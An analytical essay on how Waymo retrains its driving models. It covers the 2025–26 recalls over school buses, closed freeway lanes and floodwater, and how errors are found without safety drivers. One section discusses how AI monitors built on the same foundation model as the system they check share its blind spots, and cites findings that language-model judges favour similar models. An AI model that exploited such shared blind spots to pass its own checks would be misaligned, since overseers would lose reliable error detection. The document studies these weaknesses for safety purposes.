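*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), the newest reply to the 2020 result, proves that under two conditions retraining can settle no matter how strongly the model influences its data. Part of the outcome must be independent of the model, like the 2 seconds in the example, and training must penalize large predictions heavily enough.

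In the diverging case above, a penalty with a weight of 1 halves every retrained prediction. The sequence becomes 2, 2.5, 2.875 and so on, and settles at 4 seconds. But drivers facing a car that waits 4 seconds would hesitate for 2 + 1.5 × 4 = 8 seconds, so the penalty stops the divergence but leaves the prediction permanently at half the actual hesitation. Hardt's guarantee covers only the pattern of the predictions, such as which junctions have longer waits than others, and not their overall size.

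Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback. The first two changes in the table's right-hand column are 3 and 4.5 seconds, and dividing the second by the first gives ε, which is 1.5. An operator could measure ε the same way from three successive versions, as long as nothing else about the traffic had changed between them.

The 2020 guarantee doesn't apply to a neural network driving model, because the network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) offers a guarantee that doesn't require the loss to be convex in the parameters and depends instead on how the data respond to the model's predictions. Using any of these results would require knowing how strongly a robotaxi fleet influences its own data, and Waymo's accounts of its training give no figure for this.

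My best reading of the mechanism is that a few thousand cars spread over several cities probably change human driving only slightly.

Driverless cars have much more influence over which situations they meet, because each car's own choices lead it into them. Hardt's result still holds if situations become more or less common, as long as none disappears from the records. A fleet that has stopped attempting some manoeuvre does not meet that condition, and retraining alone will not bring the manoeuvre back.

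### A repair can break something else

A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so changing them to improve one behaviour can make another worse, which engineers call a regression. For instance, one Waymo software release changed how the company's cars behaved at school buses.

Waymo used to have separate models for jobs such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. It has moved to fewer, larger models because the many small ones became impossible to maintain and large models make better use of the data. Engineers could once retrain the traffic-light model without changing the pedestrian model, but with larger models it is harder to keep a change to one job from affecting others.

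The overall fault rate can fall even as a dangerous fault becomes more common. Suppose a new version cuts harsh braking from 100 cases per million miles to 80, but misreads a police officer's signal 3 times per million miles instead of once. Total faults fall from 101 to 83, although the more dangerous fault has tripled.

Waymo's review partly guards against this. Favarò and colleagues describe collision-avoidance tests in which each group of similar scenarios has its own minimum score, so a gain with other cars cannot make up for a failure with cyclists. Within a group, however, all results count towards a single grade, so better results could hide a regression in one unusual scenario. The review also compares predicted collisions with those of earlier releases. The board combines the twelve criteria by judgement, without a formula or fixed order of priority.

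Waymo argues that end-to-end networks make such problems worse because their actions are hard to explain. Its own system produces intermediate results that engineers can check, such as a list of the objects around the car, and a separate onboard layer checks each planned path. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the most testing behind it, but the argument about checking still seems sound. If a retrained car starts to misjudge cyclists, an engineer can at least use the object list to see whether the car failed to detect them or detected them and planned badly.

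### The measure can leave something out

Reinforcement learning improves whatever earns reward, and the outer loop fixes whatever the Critic flags. Waymo says the Critic covers several things, including safety, traffic law, smooth turning and comfortable braking. Those are mostly qualities of one car's driving, but some harms appear only when many cars do the same thing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many asked at once that a backlog formed, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

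People wrote that rule, so the fault did not come from training, but a measure used in training could easily have the same omission. Asking for help is sensible for each car considered alone, but the problems it causes depend on how many others are asking. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the outage, and suggested that such a jam may be hard to clear if the operator treats each vehicle as independent.

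The criteria Waymo had published seven months earlier already covered improper stops and delays to other vehicles, with targets that depend on fleet size. But these targets are rates, and a rate can be acceptable over a year that includes one very bad afternoon. Zoox's single number leaves out more, since it does not count a car that blocks a fire engine without causing a collision or injury.

Adding information the cars lacked can also cause regressions. After the outage, Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". The change must not also make them cross more decisively where one light has failed and cross traffic still has green.

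### Four thousand copies of one driver

A software release copies any undetected fault to the whole fleet. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November. An earlier recall, in June, covered almost 4,000 cars, all of which had the fault, according to *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026). Engineers call this a common-cause error, meaning that one fault makes many units fail in the same way.

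Compare two groups of 4,000 that meet the same confusing road layout.

- **Human drivers.** Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading the layout, independently of the others. On average four of them do, and the chance that more than ten do is about 0.3%.
- **Copies of one program.** The program misreads one layout in every 1,000, and does so every time. Averaged over many layouts, there are again four errors per layout. But at 999 layouts no car goes wrong, and at the remaining one all 4,000 do.

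Both groups could have the same number of errors per million miles. The difference between them matters to anyone who has to deal with the errors as they happen, such as remote assistance staff, who can handle four cars that need help at once but not 4,000.

Human drivers' errors are not fully independent, since black ice or a badly placed sign can catch out many of them at once. Cars with the same software may also avoid repeating an error because they approach a layout from different angles or in different light. But they sometimes do repeat one. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to the same wrong prediction of how the towed vehicle would move.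 If two human drivers each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the pickup, the chance of both hitting it would be 1 in a million.

Copying also lets one repair reach every car. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the Phoenix collisions and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January. A gradual rollout limits how many cars have a new fault at first, but it does not protect against a fault already in the old version.

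### Do the Driver, Simulator and Critic share blind spots?

The same concern applies to the models that check the Driver. The Critic and the Simulator are built on the same Waymo Foundation Model as the Driver, so a weakness in that model could leave the three together little better at catching errors than one alone. If it represents a rare hand signal poorly, for example, the Driver may ignore the signal, the Critic may not flag the error, and the Simulator may never produce a convincing version of the signal to test.

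Waymo presents the Critic as the safeguard, and says that without a good one the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Using a separate model does help, since the Critic has its own training and task. But the Critic can catch a mistake by the Driver only if it doesn't make the same mistake itself, and the two models' shared origin makes them more likely to make the same mistakes.

Research on language models suggests that the worry is realistic. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their mistakes were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually match on 91%, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so the simpler measure on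 which the paper builds gives them a similarity of 0.5. The paper's own measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

The researchers then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The study also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so choosing a judge from another company may not solve the problem.

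Waymo's Critic has advantages those judges lacked. It reviews a record that includes what happened next, so it can learn from a near miss that the Driver failed to predict. It can check some faults, such as crossing a solid line, against measured positions with little judgement. Complaints from riders and the public come from outside the system. The Simulator may also be less closely related to the Driver than Waymo's first account implies, because the company built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that learned from a large and varied collection of videos. But Waymo trained part of the Driver using Gemini, another Google model, and it does not say how much Gemini and Genie 3 have in common.

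These advantages help most with errors that leave a physical trace, and least with those that have no consequences, such as passing a stopped school bus when no child steps out. The Critic then has to detect the error without physical evidence, so a blind spot inherited from the foundation model would do the most damage in these cases. Waymo could test for such blind spots by having people review a random sample of trips that the Critic had passed as good, and publish how many faults they found.

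## What do Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 show about how errors arise, surface and return?

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In spring 2026, some of its cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo reports no collisions in either case, so both errors left little physical evidence. The company changed its software in response to each error, but its cars later repeated both.

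Much of the public detail comes from recalls, which are a manufacturer's formal notices to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns all the cars in these recalls, so it had no customers to notify and could change the whole fleet itself. NHTSA publishes the notices, but Waymo writes them, so the stated causes are the company's own explanation.

### How one release changed the cars' behaviour at school buses

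Passing a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out is illegal in all 50 US states.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, for example when a city bus was trying to pull out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software release of 20 August 2025 changed how a different part of the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car drive past the extended stop arm.

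The manoeuvre had no purpose because, as Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, a loading bus doesn't move until its driver closes the door and turns off the signals.

Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which makes it a regression. It would have been easy to miss in a test of the predictions alone, because a wrong prediction about a bus is harmless until another part of the software acts on it.

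The dates below come from the same filing, except the start of the federal investigation, which comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it before the stop arm retracts (the first known event) |
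| 25 September | Police issue the first of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | An internal safety committee approves an urgent fix, outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages; the last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November |
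| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo finished installing the new software on every car eight weeks after the first known event. It filed the recall more than three weeks after that.

Waymo's cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, a month before the release, so those miles could not have revealed a fault that the release introduced. Koopman argues that miles driven on old versions are doubtful evidence about the current one, and calls the incidents a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. That seems too strong, since most of a new release presumably behaves like the last one, but old mileage is least informative about what the release changed.

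### Who noticed

Waymo's monitoring picked up the event of 22 September, but the company only later identified it as the first of a series. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. The two may or may not be the same event, because Waymo's filing describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and NHTSA describes one that stopped. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that a local television station, WXIA, broadcast a video of a Waymo car passing a bus that month.

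NHTSA opened its investigation because of the media coverage. It had one incident on file, but reasoned that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had probably produced others. Waymo says only that its engineers found the cause in "October 2025", which could be before or after NHTSA stepped in. Koopman says that Waymo reacted only under public pressure, but according to the filing, the engineers were following up a rise in the company's own figures.

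Most of the publicly known violations come from Austin, where every school bus carries cameras. According to School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, a contractor, BusPatrol, installs the cameras and is paid from the fines. When a vehicle passes a stopped bus, police check the video and send the owner a $300 citation. The cameras were intended for human drivers, under a 2015 city ordinance, but they recorded violations by Waymo's cars in the same way.

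Austin's schools had documented 19 violations by late November 2025, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. Estimates of the number of Waymo cars in Austin at the time range from just over 100 to 200, or 3–7% of the vehicles in the recall, yet the city accounted for three-quarters of the 25 violations. If cars elsewhere had committed violations at the same rate, the total would have been several hundred. That is only a rough guide, because cities differ in how many children travel by school bus. Still, the distribution of known violations largely reflects where the cameras are.

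### Why the fix did not end the violations

The Austin school district told NHTSA that five of its incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some may have occurred while the update was still reaching cars. Electrek reported that the district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required" and asked Waymo to stay off the roads during school pick-up and drop-off hours.

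On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced the recall less than two weeks later, but refused to stop driving at those times.

In early December the school district let Waymo run tests with district buses in a parking lot, and Waymo updated the software again a couple of weeks later. The violations continued in January. On the 12th, a stopped car drove past a bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB lists another incident on the 14th involving a bus on a special-needs route. On the 19th, a car drove past a bus while children were waiting to cross, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*.

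The recall filing explains only some of this. It describes cars that stop or slow for a bus and then move off too early. Koopman says that in many of the videos the car does not visibly slow down, and a fix for cars that move off too early would not prevent those failures. The filing also does not cover a human mistake like the one on 12 January.

Waymo itself seems to have suspected other causes. Its November update included changes to behaviour around school buses beyond the one that the recall describes. The company also told an Austin television station that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". Light patterns have nothing to do with whether a car is blocking a bus, so the software was probably also misreading the signals at times. Passing a stopped bus had at least two causes, which look the same on video, and the repair that Waymo described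 in the recall addressed one of them.

#### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was good enough. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query can lead to a demand for a new recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

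Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's public summary shows eight citations from Austin but redacts both the total number of incidents and the number that Waymo reported.

The Austin district's count rose from 19 incidents in late November to 25 by 10 February. Even if all five of the disputed November incidents came after the fix, adding the six later ones makes at most 11 of 25. For most of NHTSA's incidents to fall after the fix, the agency must have counted many from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records.

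A majority of incidents after the fix also doesn't mean that the cars got worse. The faulty release was on most of the fleet for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and nearly a year has passed since. In an invented example, 40 incidents in 9 school weeks before the fix and 60 in 35 school weeks after it would produce the majority NHTSA described, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. Incidents in Austin did become less frequent, from 19 in about the first 14 weeks of the school year to six in the next 11, which included the Christmas holiday.

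Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. That is weak evidence of improvement where buses have no cameras, but it would be stronger in Austin, where buses do. If the winter's rate had continued, the cameras there would have recorded a dozen or more further violations in the school weeks between March and November. If Waymo's claim is right, some later change probably worked, and the incidents after the fix may be concentrated in the winter of 2025–26. NHTSA has the dates that would confirm this, but they are not public.

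### Did the cars do worse than human drivers?

Waymo says its cars handle school buses better than people do. Koopman and an article in School Transportation News both say the cars did much worse. Their estimates use nearly the same count of violations but divide it by different quantities.

| | Koopman | School Transportation News |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo violations in Austin | 24 | 25 |
| Waymo cars in Austin | 200 | Just over 100 |
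| All recorded violations | More than 7,000 | About 8,000 |
| Comparison group | About 700,000 residents | 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin |
| Waymo's rate | 12 per 100 cars | 1 per 4 cars |
| Human rate | About 1 per 100 | 1 per 263 vehicles |
| Waymo's rate is higher by a factor of | About 12 | About 65 |

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, rounds the first estimate to "perhaps 10x worse" and calls it a back-of-the-envelope analysis.

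Both estimates count violations per car, and a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that the fleet had 2,000 cars and drove two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per car. If the fleet already had the 3,067 cars in the December recall, the average was about 650 miles. A private car in the US drives perhaps 220 miles a week. Adjusting for distance cuts Koopman's factor of 12 to about 3 or 4, and the factor of 65 to between 14 and 22.

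Distance is only a stand-in for how often a car meets a stopped school bus. Robotaxis also work at night, when there are no school buses, so they may meet fewer per mile than a commuter does. But many of the 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin must rarely enter the school district, which makes human drivers look better than they are. Waymo's cars probably did do worse than human drivers in Austin during those months, but these figures don't show by how much.

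Koopman also concludes that human drivers are easier to train than a robotaxi, citing an Austin police finding that about 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. This argument is weaker, because a driver may avoid a second ticket simply by not meeting many more buses. If only about 1% of drivers are caught in a semester, fewer than 1% of those would be caught again by chance, even if they learned nothing from the ticket.

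Waymo has provided less information that can be checked. In a statement on 23 January 2026, quoted by Education Week (2026), its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that none of the incidents involved a collision. He also said the company was confident that its "safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers".

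The statement doesn't include the number of those encounters in which the bus had stopped and was showing its signals. "Safety performance" could also refer to collisions rather than violations. Having no collisions is weak evidence of outperforming human drivers, because most people who illegally pass a school bus don't hit anyone either. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing includes neither the human rate nor Waymo's own.

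The two sides may also be talking about different periods. Axios reports that Waymo believed its cars had become better than human drivers with the 17 November update. Most of the 24 violations in Koopman's estimate happened before then, so Waymo's cars could have been several times worse than human drivers in October and better by the spring.

A fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers would use each group's rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus and how the company had first learned of each incident.

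### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway case moved faster at first. This table uses the dates in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as Waymo amended it on 2 July. It adds the autumn incidents that Rivers reports from Waymo's later filing, and the filing date from Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
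|---|---|
| 11 April | A car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Five more entries of the same kind in Phoenix |
| 20 April | Waymo's safety committee begins to review the events, and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
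| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software |
| 25 June | Freeway trips begin to resume |
| 29 June | All driverless cars have the new software |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
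| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, 26E086, which covers all 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo does not attribute this fault to any single release, as it did the school bus fault. The recall covers vehicles with production dates going back to March 2022. The cars may never have handled freeway closures reliably. If so, more freeway driving would have exposed the weakness.

The filing doesn't say how Waymo learned of the entries. Waymo's committee met on 20 April, a day after the five entries but nine days after the single entry on 11 April. In May, passengers noticed the errors. One told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a place where lanes were merging. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a Bay Area couple said police had followed their car through the construction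 zone. A passenger who sees cones and workers outside can tell that something is wrong, but nobody was in the car that passed the Austin bus on 12 January.

In Phoenix, the cars entered closed lanes because they failed to recognise signs at the ramps. In the Bay Area, they drove in between cones because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo's measures after Phoenix dealt with awareness of closures but, as with the school buses, left other causes in place, and within a month cars were driving in between cones.

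The June remedy was broader. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone. The last car was repaired six weeks after the Bay Area events.

The next entry on record came on 1 October, 98 days after freeway trips resumed. There were at least 13 entries in 38 days before the recall and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, when the fleet was about 16% larger. That looks like very little improvement, but these counts are not adjusted for the number of freeway trips in each period. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so the raw counts probably understate the spring rate per trip.

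The entries also came in clusters, as common-cause errors tend to. Of the 24 in the table, 15 happened on three days: 19 April, 18 May and 9 November. The first entry of the day is a useful warning only if someone can act on it before the next car arrives.

In the spring, Waymo restricted its own freeway driving within about a day of each cluster, but in the autumn entries continued for more than five weeks before California's ban. The day before the ban, a Waymo car also tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately holding back freeway traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

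The second recall describes "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on the remedy at the end of November, and the cars stay off freeways until it has one.

### Fixing the software or narrowing the conditions

A company can respond to a fault by changing how its cars drive or by keeping them out of the conditions in which the fault appears. Waymo's recall for flooded roads shows how quickly a company can keep its cars out of such conditions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car came to deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The software detected the water and slowed the car but did not stop it.

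That same day, in response to this single event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its whole fleet from driving at times and in places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. In the filing, which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo calls this an interim remedy while it develops a final one.

A restriction like this works even if nobody understands the fault, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. But it leaves the fault in the software. The May freeway restriction worked until Waymo lifted it, and after that, keeping cars out of closed freeway lanes depended on the new software.

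Waymo relied on software alone to handle school buses. Koopman argues that the company should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operating conditions until it could show that the cars handled them properly. It could have used safety drivers near schools, or routed its cars away from bus stops at the times and locations the district publishes. The software could also have treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading.

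One reader of Koopman's essay objected that keeping driverless cars on the road saves lives if they are much safer overall and worse only in a few rare situations, which would support Waymo's refusal to stop driving during school hours. People who can't get a robotaxi may drive themselves, and human drivers pass school buses too. Koopman sets a stricter standard, that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, so good results elsewhere cannot excuse a failure in a clear-cut one.

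The reader's argument works best against a ban on all driving and is much weaker against the narrower measures, which would have kept most of the service running. If Waymo had avoided known bus stops for an hour or two in the morning and afternoon, it would have lost some trips and driven some longer routes. That is a smaller sacrifice than stopping freeway driving, which Waymo did within a day in May.

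Sometimes it is hardly possible to narrow the conditions, as the other recall of 19 November shows. It concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand, which can happen at any junction without notice. According to Claims Journal, the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been following an officer's signals until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped.

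Waymo finished the software update for this fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The June remedy for closed lanes went more than three months before its first recorded failure, so it is too early to know whether this update will keep working.

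## Why are errors harder to find when nobody checks each decision?

To learn whether its November update for hand-directed traffic works, Waymo needs someone or something to detect the failures. A safety driver detects some of them. If the car passes too close to a cyclist and the safety driver grabs the wheel, the log records the takeover, and engineers know which second of the drive to review. With no safety driver, the cyclist wobbles and rides on. The log still contains the distance between the car and the cyclist, but nothing distinguishes that second from the rest of the fleet's driving, which now exceeds 4 million miles a week.

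An override is a person's rejection of a single decision, such as a driver taking over from a self-driving car or a clinician declining a recommended infusion rate. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how developers review each takeover to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. Takeovers reveal errors before any harm occurs, including errors that would never have led to a crash.

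A safety driver's takeovers are a noisy signal of the car's errors, since a nervous driver takes over needlessly and a distracted one misses things. Takeovers also hide how the car would have coped, so Waymo seems right to argue that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that people "might unconsciously smooth over". A driverless fleet therefore produces more information about its own errors than a supervised one, but it has no takeovers to show where those errors occurred. Crashes reveal very few of them, since Waymo's cars are in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles.

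### Checks on board the car

The closest substitute for a person's approval is software that checks each decision before a self-driving car acts on it. Waymo describes its onboard validation layer as a separate AI system that tests every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that violates them or risks a collision. The company gives no figures for how many bad paths the layer stops or how many good ones it blocks by mistake.

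Waymo's validation layer doesn't stop every error. The company's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 11 times in October and November 2026, after it had described the layer. If the software hasn't recognised that a lane is closed, a plan to continue along it can still pass as physically possible and legal.

Researchers have published rates for simpler monitors. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested one on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule was that while anything the detector has classified as a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead, the detector must report it with more than 80% confidence in at least 90% of video frames. A small program checked the detector's output against the rule.

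In 100 ordinary drives, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the safety requirement 31 times without signalling a problem, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor had been tracking her and raised the alarm when she disappeared from the detector's output.

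The rule missed two failures because it covered only doubtful or flickering detections. In both, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification. They could close it with another rule, but somebody has to think of each rule first, and the errors that matter most here are those nobody anticipated.

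The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because even with no false alarms in 100 drives, the true rate could be as high as 3.6% by the paper's calculation. At that rate, a real car might brake hard for no reason on one drive in 28, and sudden braking on a clear road is dangerous.

A monitor that checks only a car's perception may miss errors in its planning. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated collisions between two driving models and a road user that behaved dangerously. One model had detected the other road user in 95.9% of its collisions and the second in 95.8%, so in nearly all of them the error was in planning. When the threat came from the side, one of the models crashed in half of all runs, although its detection was best there.

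The car also has to respond safely once an error is detected. In tests of another monitor, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that late or missing detection played a part in only 9 of the 30 remaining failures. Most of the 30 came after the monitor had handed control to a backup, which could not always recover in dense traffic.

### Detectors of unfamiliar scenes

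Another approach uses a detector to estimate how much the current scene differs from the training data, without needing a rule for each error. When the difference is large, the car slows down or requests help.

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) tests a way to detect scenes that are unfamiliar to a car's prediction model. A car can't check its prediction of the next five seconds until they have passed, but it has already recorded the last five. The method hides the second half of that history, has a model predict it from the first half, and compares the prediction with what happened. It then calculates how strongly the model's internal state would have to change to fit the true movement. A large value suggests an unfamiliar scene.

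The test data came from real roads, and the unfamiliar scenes were from cities and weather that were not in the training data. The usual score for such detectors, AUROC, is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar scene as stranger than a random familiar one, so random guessing would score 50%. The best earlier method scored 56.8% and the new one 71.0%.

Raising the AUROC from 71% to 95% is a big improvement, but the detector is still far from good enough for a car to act on. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 71% would have to flag about 69% of familiar scenes to catch 90% of unfamiliar ones. With an AUROC of 95%, it would still have to flag about 15%.

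*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that its detector scores 95% when it knows in advance what kind of change to expect, and 89.5% when it doesn't. False alarms stay stable either way, but without that knowledge the delay before an alarm grows from about 8 time steps to 12. If there are ten steps in a second, a car at 25 mph covers about 45 feet in 12 steps.

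Restricting where the cars drive does not remove the need for these detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a scene can lie within a system's permitted operating conditions and still be unfamiliar to the model, because the training data covered it poorly. A model can also have learned the wrong thing about a common scene, which seems worse to me. For example, Waymo's cars had already encountered many school buses when they began to pass them.

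### Reviewing the records afterwards

Waymo's Critic has more time than an onboard monitor, and it can use data recorded after each event. But it searches for rare events in an enormous amount of ordinary driving, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms to sort through.

Suppose a self-driving fleet drives 4 million miles in a week and makes one error per 100,000 miles, or 40 errors. A reviewer program catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one good mile in 1,000. It produces 36 correct flags and about 4,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are real errors. Engineers can raise the threshold until the number of flags is manageable, but the program then misses more errors, starting with the faintest.

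Waymo has published neither rate for the Critic. The nearest measurement I know of comes from Jang (2026), *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from the written accounts that companies file with NHTSA after a crash. The reports also record where each vehicle was damaged, in separate fields that the model was not given. Those fields indicate that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, and the model identified it as such in 7 of them.

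According to Jang, the operator writes the account and the model follows the operator's framing, even when instructed to use only the points of contact. The accounts also leave out information. In 237 of 512 crashes where the form named a police agency, the model classified the crash as too minor to report to the police, and the account had not mentioned the police.

The Critic works from sensor data, which nobody has phrased to suit the company, so I expect it to do much better at this task. Omissions are the more general problem, because a reviewer can only review what the record contains. If the car never registered a closure sign, the processed record may not contain one either.

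### Outside observers

People and cameras outside the company can record the car's behaviour directly, as the bus cameras in Austin did. These records are useful mainly because they are independent of the Driver's training, but they capture only some of the car's errors. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on somebody happening to catch a robotaxi committing a violation, and asks whether other companies would know about such violations before the videos reached social media.

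Outsiders also notice some errors far more readily than others. Anyone can recognise the error when a car passes a school bus with its stop arm out, but hardly anyone will report a car for following a cyclist slightly too closely. If a car waits because it has mistaken a bin for a child, the wait can look sensible, and a bystander can't tell that the car made an error.

Federal reporting covers only crashes, so it doesn't fill the gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, adds in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that companies don't have to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

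### What several imperfect checks add up to

No single check has to be very good if there are several of them, provided they miss different things. The chance that two checks both miss an error is

chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it, given that the first has.

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and are independent, together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If the second check misses half of the errors the first one missed, together they miss 5%. If both miss the same errors, they still miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing.

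The perception and planning software in a driving system are unlikely to fail independently, because planning uses perception's output. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) accounts for this in one experiment by assuming that planning fails once in a million hazards when perception has detected the hazard properly and once in a thousand when it hasn't. Under those assumptions, perception that failed on one hazard in 1,000 would double the overall failure rate compared with perfect perception. The paper predicts that joint failures will be rare, but its failure rates are assumed, and nobody has published measured rates for a commercial fleet.

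Comparing two lists of errors to estimate how many both missed can fail badly. Suppose the Critic finds 90 errors in a month, a separate team of human reviewers finds 90, and 81 are on both lists. The Critic found 90% of the errors the humans found, so its 90 finds should be about 90% of all errors, which puts the total at about 100. The two lists together contain 99, so only one error seems to be missing.

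If there are also ten errors that neither check can detect, perhaps because the sensors recorded nothing useful, the two lists and the estimate stay the same, but 11 errors are missing. Comparing two checks reveals the errors that one of them misses, but not those that both must miss. An outside camera can therefore be more useful than a third internal reviewer with a better detection rate.

### How much a clean record proves

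If the checks find nothing, how low must the error rate be? A short derivation gives the answer.

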